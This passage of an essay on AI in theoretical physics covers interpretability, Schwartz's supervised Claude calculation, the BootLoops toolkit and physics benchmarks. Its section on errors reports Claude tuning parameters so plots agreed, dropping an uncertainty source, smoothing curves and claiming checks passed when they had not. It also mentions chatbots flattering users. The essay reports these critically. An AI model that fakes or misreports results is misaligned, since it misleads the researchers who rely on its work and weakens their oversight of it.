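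Her argument that scientists need interpretability is stronger. She describes a model that classified medical x-rays well when they came from one laboratory and badly when they came from another, because it relied largely on the laboratories' markings at the edges of the images. She argues that unless scientists know how a model reaches its answers, they must either use it only where they can already check those answers or accept unknown risks.

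### Checking a result without understanding it

Particle physicists can partly avoid this dilemma because they can measure a tagger's error rate without explaining any of its decisions. A top quark usually appears together with its antiparticle. When the antiparticle decays in an unmistakable way, the jet on the other side almost certainly comes from a top quark. Experimenters collect such events from real data and count how often the tagger recognises the jet.

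This works for particles that experimenters can already produce and identify. It helps much less in a search for something new and rare. Schwartz points out that a cosmic ray arriving at the wrong moment can look like such a signal, and a physicist who knows what the network responds to has a better chance of telling the two apart.

Some physicists are content if people can check AI's results. In the Physics World feature *AI's black box problem*, by Malone, David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow ranks reproducibility above interpretability. Admir Greljo of the University of Basel sees no fundamental obstacle to fully autonomous AI scientists. People could verify their work, he says, by repeating the calculations and testing the predictions.

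Experiments cannot settle whether a correct prediction that nobody understands is still physics. Malone recalls the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* whose answer to everything is 42, given to beings who no longer know the question. Krenn and colleagues write that if a machine found the best possible material for batteries, chemists would understand it only if they could use the underlying principle elsewhere.

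A sufficiently capable machine could also apply the principle elsewhere. In his 2024 slides, Schwartz imagines one that understands the theory of everything, finds practical uses for it and dumbs it down so that people get the general idea. He says he does not understand the proof of Fermat's last theorem but is glad that somebody does, and he asks whether it matters if that somebody is human. He admits that physicists do not want to leave the understanding to a machine, but says this may be the best they will get. For Krenn, who regards understanding everything from first principles as the whole goal of physics, that outcome would be a failure however well the machine's predictions worked.

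### From classifying collisions to building theories

A top tagger is weak evidence about theories because it does not contain one. It learns from a simulator that people wrote using laws they already knew. People cannot follow the complicated function that sorts the resulting jets. This is a bit like the weather, which is hard to predict even though the laws governing air and water are familiar. A network could be completely opaque in this way without having discovered any concept that people could not understand.

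Schwartz recognises part of this difficulty. In his slides, he divides the use of machine learning in physics into data science, where most of the progress had come by 2024, and the largely symbolic problems of theoretical physics. He expected language models to bridge the two. But language models, unlike taggers, write out their reasoning in words and equations that people can read, which weakens his argument.

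Kagan-Kans describes how this helped in the test of 50 unpublished physics problems. The physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues at first marked nearly 90% of GPT-6 Astra's answers correct. They then showed the model the human solutions to the remaining problems and asked where it had gone wrong. It replied that the humans had made the mistakes, and in nearly every case it was right. Its written arguments could persuade the physicists when a bare score could not, because they identified specific errors to look for. The physicists could check those errors even if the arguments didn't faithfully describe how the model had reached its answers. Following such arguments can require expertise, as Schwartz found when he checked Claude's calculations.

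In his 2022 comment, Schwartz praised the language model Minerva for showing its work, but he based his case against interpretability on taggers, which do not show theirs. Language models write in human notation because they learned from human texts. If they came to train themselves, as Schwartz expects, and were rewarded only for correct predictions, their training would do less to keep their notation readable to people.

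## Research with AI models and the dispute over choosing questions

In December 2025, Schwartz began testing whether a language model could do a real calculation in theoretical physics under his supervision. He chose the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron–positron collision. The standard approximations give nonsensical results at a kink in its distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and Schwartz wanted a prediction that worked there.

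Schwartz began by asking all the leading models for the complete paper in a single prompt, and they "all failed pitifully." He then guided Claude Opus 4.5 through the work using only written instructions. He could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he could pass on other models' calculations if those had also come from text prompts alone. If the paper succeeded, he would know that prompts were enough to produce it.

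Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each drafted a plan, and they merged these into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude saved the results of each task in a separate file to look up later. Running the stages took about two and a half hours, and by the end of the third day there was a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. Getting the results right took about a week. The finished paper came out on 5 January 2026, after two weeks of work and more than 110 drafts.

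The paper contains a new factorization theorem, which splits a hard calculation into parts that physicists can work out separately, and predictions that they can compare with collision data. Schwartz's tenfold speed-up and his second-year rating come from this project. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so the rating describes what a model can do when its supervisor can recognise a wrong answer.

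### Errors in a polished draft

Claude's draft looked professional but was full of mistakes. Schwartz found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the errors behind the disagreement. When he asked for a plot with an uncertainty band combining three sources of error, Claude left one out because including it made the band too wide, then smoothed the curve to make it look better.

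Claude's checks were also unreliable. When Schwartz asked it to verify its formulas, it reported success in documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. It had also assumed that a low-energy particle shifts the C-parameter in proportion to the particle's energy. When it started again from first principles, it found that the shift depends on the square of the particle's momentum out of the plane. Claude tended to stop looking after finding one error, so Schwartz had to keep asking until it found no more.

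The worst mistake was in the factorization formula, on which all the later calculations depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first. He needed hours to confirm it, but Claude fixed it after a short prompt that told it which part was wrong and that it had to derive a new function for that part.

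Expert judgment limited this project more than calculation did. Claude did not know which standard cross-checks to run, but it could do one in about five minutes once Schwartz named it. He estimates that a student might need two weeks for each. Having other models check the work helped, but he still found a few places where Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed the same terms.

A commenter in an online discussion cited these failures as signs of misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues something other than what its users want. The term fits Claude's behaviour, since Schwartz asked for a correct result and Claude produced one that only looked correct. Schwartz also attributes a motive to Claude, writing that it faked results "hoping I wouldn't notice," but the drafts cannot establish one. A model whose training rewarded answers that people liked could produce the same plots without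 intending to deceive.

### BootLoops

By October 2026, Schwartz had stopped fighting Claude and begun letting it look for problems that suited its abilities, as he describes in *Claude-shaped science*. This approach led to the BootLoops toolkit, whose programs come from particle physics, mathematics, statistics and computer science. Claude can extend the toolkit as it works.

The design guards against much of what went wrong in December. The programs compute every number, and Schwartz states that "no result rests on the model's judgment." One use is to find exact formulas for Feynman integrals, the integrals that Feynman diagrams represent. He accepts a formula only if it agrees to at least 30 digits with an independent numerical calculation, at points not used to derive it. A curve smoothed only to look right would fail this test. Thirty integrals have passed. Fifteen agree with published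 results, and he could find no earlier calculation of the rest.

Similar integrals appear in other sciences, as a toy example in the BootLoops paper shows. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses. If the coin is fair, the probability of that particular sequence is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. If the coin has an unknown bias x, and every value of x is equally likely beforehand, the probability is

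∫₀¹ x⁸(1 − x)² dx = 1/495.

The data are therefore about 2.1 times as probable if the bias is unknown, which is weak evidence against a fair coin. Biologists comparing evolutionary trees need the same kind of integral, with branch lengths in place of x, and usually estimate it by random sampling. Feynman integrals also consist of polynomials raised to powers, so programs physicists wrote to simplify them can sometimes give biologists an exact answer.

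According to DeepTech's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), Schwartz and Claude tackled 36 problems in 18 fields within three months. In *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (2026), Zinner describes one from ecology. Stephen Hubbell had proposed that chance alone, through random births, deaths and migration, could explain the changing mix of tree species in a forest. In 2005 Rampal Etienne published an equation to test this against tree counts, but it was too laborious to evaluate at scale. BootLoops made the calculation possible for census data from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The mix of species there changed 4.5 times faster than Hubbell's theory allows. This is evidence against pure chance, but it does not show what else is at work, and Zinner notes that ecologists already had other ways to investigate the theory.

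In the project that produced the forest result, many of the connections Claude found between fields were at first "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable," according to the summary of Schwartz's essay. His experience in particle physics had not prepared him to judge what was important to ecologists or geneticists, so he worked with specialists who steered the project towards questions that mattered in their fields.

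This is better evidence about taste than the December experiment, in which Schwartz chose the problem. Here Claude made much of the choice itself, and specialists often had to correct it. The test is still imperfect because Claude was looking for uses for an existing set of tools, and people who do that also produce many correct results that nobody needs.

### Creativity and taste

Schwartz calls AI models "profoundly creative" and says they lack only taste. People acquire it through long experience, and he expects models to acquire it too. Until then, he told the Denver audience in March 2026, choosing problems is the fundamental thing people can do that AI has not mastered. APS News' *How are physicists feeling about AI?* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Once you specify the problem clearly, the solution will be almost automatic."

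Some physicists already act as if a competitor using AI could answer their research questions quickly. Chang reports in The New York Times that the astrophysicist Janna Levin says little about her current work, in case someone enters her idea into a new AI model and publishes first.

Speaking in a personal capacity after Schwartz in Denver, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind rejected the idea that AI is steadily taking over what physicists do. Chua quotes him as saying that asking questions is the essence of being a good physicist and "at least so far, 100% our domain." Ginsberg argued that language models give the consensus response to hard questions, whereas physicists are at their best when they depart from it. Simona Mei of Université Paris Cité, whom APS News interviewed, similarly worries that AI favours what many people have repeated, when the information that solves a problem may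 be something few have ever written down.

The two speakers agreed more than they seemed to. Both thought that people still choose the questions, and each predicted that AI might learn to ask good ones within a decade. They disagreed about whether models are original. Ginsberg said that models were then "completely incapable" of giving an answer that departs from the consensus. That claim is hard to maintain after GPT-6 Astra correctly contradicted experts about their own calculations. But the experts could settle those cases by redoing the calculation, and there is no comparably quick way to find out whether an unfashionable research direction is good.

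Douglas Natelson, a physicist who writes the blog Nanoscale Views, is sceptical about creativity too. In *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, Natelson (2026) calls Schwartz's claim about it provocative and notes that Schwartz is not exactly unbiased, since the essay appears on Anthropic's website and recommends a subscription. Natelson finds that AI tools work best in areas people have already explored. A colleague tried them on little-studied problems in higher dimensions and found them much less effective.

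In a comment under Natelson's post, Matthew Foster argues that theoretical physics has mostly advanced through toy models simple enough to solve, and that brute-force search will not find such models for many systems in higher dimensions. Another commenter gives the example of particles filling a third of the sites on a lattice. There are 84 ways to place 3 particles on 9 sites, 1.25 billion ways to place 12 on 36, and about 2 × 10²¹ ways to place 27 on 81. Faster computation helps little when the number of arrangements grows this quickly. Somebody has to find a simpler model that keeps the essential physics, and knowing which simplifications are worth trying is a large part of taste.

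### What the tests measure

The strongest evidence that models can do the calculations is *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), the test on which GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of 50 unpublished problems correctly. Most contributors changed the conditions of a calculation from one of their recent papers, so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem is based on a paper about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime, and the model must calculate the corresponding result in four dimensions. To do this, it has to find the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, taking care near the points where they become singular. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to solve the problem.

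Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. It still got 92% right without internet access, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature. Some experts had used AI while preparing their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that a few answers had leaked to the companies. But such leaks would not explain how Astra found mistakes in the experts' solutions. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the wrong answers, told Kagan-Kans that he now has Astra check one of his old papers every day and nearly always gets comments back.

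The test leaves out most of what comes before a calculation. Chandra and colleagues say that theorists have to construct theories, ask the right questions about them and turn those questions into calculations before a problem of this kind exists. They also advised contributors to publish important results instead of submitting them for the test. In their view, agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

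A harder test, *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It contains 56 tasks from 42 physicists, each based on the contributor's own research. The original projects took about 270 days on average. An agent receives the kind of instructions a supervisor might give at the start of a project, but is not told which method to use. It must survey the literature, plan and carry out the work, and write a paper. It passes only if its numbers are right and the paper meets every requirement the contributor considers essential.

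| Test | What the model is given | What it must produce | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | A question with a definite answer | The answer | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| PHYRD, "Discover" part | A theory with changed conditions and questions about it | A worked solution | 32 of 43 (74%) without tools |
| FrontierPhysics | The goal of a research project | Numerical results and a paper | At most 46 of 168 attempts (27%) |

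The *PHYRD* figure comes from a test of five models by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026). Tools helped four of them finish more problems, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. The scores in the table are not strictly comparable, because the tests used different models and grading, and FrontierPhysics also covers experimental and computational work. Still, models do worse on the tests that leave more of the research to them.

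FrontierPhysics comes closest to repeating the December experiment without a supervisor. You and colleagues reviewed Astra's attempts and attributed most failures to insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition. Gaps in knowledge and errors of execution mattered less. Schwartz had reported much the same of Claude, which could do the standard checks but not choose the right ones. On his scale, judging which approximations matter is a skill of third-year students and above, so the best agents now have some of it but fail most of the time.

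Models do not choose what to work on in any of these tests. A high score on FrontierPhysics would show that a model could run a project that a person had picked.

### Nine loops for a thousand dollars

Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to calculate a nine-loop amplitude in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. An amplitude determines how likely particles are to scatter in a particular way, and each additional loop adds a finer correction that takes far more work. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains that he wanted to see a model succeed at something he knew was hard because he had tried something similar. He chose a computation because nobody can tell how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it. Claude completed the calculation within about a month.

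On his blog, 4gravitons, von Hippel writes that for about $1,000, Claude took a significant next step in an existing research programme by following a difficult but known recipe. He thinks this provides little evidence about whether AI can make breakthroughs that define a field.

Von Hippel also doubts that better papers would be enough to replace theorists. In the 4gravitons post *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological*, he replies to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and former theoretical physicist. He supposes that an AI system could write papers that physicists enjoyed and trusted as much as those of Edward Witten, one of the most admired theorists. Even then, he argues, universities would still hire people who could win grants, and some subfields would ban AI-written work. This argument is compatible with Schwartz's forecast that machines will become better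 physicists, but it weakens the inference that the profession would then survive only as a pastime.

### Can a model learn taste?

Whether models will acquire taste depends partly on what the word means. Schwartz treats taste as a kind of prediction, which a model could in principle learn from the record of which ideas worked. Chua observes that the Denver panel seemed to mean the ability to choose questions that people find interesting. A model could predict very well which calculations will succeed and still choose ones that no physicist cares about. Roughly this happened with BootLoops, where the early results were correct but the specialists wanted different questions answered.

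Hilary Egan, a data scientist at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, told APS News that AI lacks the rapid feedback it needs to learn from mistakes in predicting complex experiments. Feedback on the choice of research directions is also slow. A computer can check a calculation in minutes, but physicists may need years to find out whether a direction was worth pursuing. The Stanford doctoral student Theodore MacMillan warns that chatbots tend to flatter users about how novel their ideas are, so a model's own assessment is not a reliable substitute for that feedback.

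The forum writer Thane Ruthenis suspects in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that companies would have to distil taste from working scientists. He finds it telling that models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, before they had produced even a small new concept. If he is right, progress in taste will depend on how much expert judgment companies can collect, and Schwartz's extrapolation from the speed of recent progress will be too optimistic. Chang reports that some physicists already avoid AI because they do not want to train it unwittingly. But a project like BootLoops can leave a written record of specialists turning down one question and proposing a better one, which is the sort of data such training would need. BootLoops does not train the model on this record, so the toolkit improves with each problem while the model's parameters stay the same.

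People also have to learn taste. Schwartz admits that the grunt work he now gives to Claude is a main way graduate students learn, though he is relieved to be rid of it. Kagan-Kans reports that in October a physicist said Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of a doctoral thesis in ten hours. The original had taken a year and 500 pages of hand calculations. Natelson objects that universities exist to educate people as well as to answer research questions, and he is not ready to believe that physics can soon stop training experts.

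A commenter under his post, who has worked in several fields, takes the opposite view. The commenter needed more than a decade of mistakes to learn to ask meaningful questions across those fields, and believes that AI would have shortened this considerably. That may well be true for someone who already knows what a good question looks like. It is much less certain for students who have never done the calculations themselves. If AI doesn't help them learn to ask good questions, people could lose some of their advantage in taste even if the models never improve.
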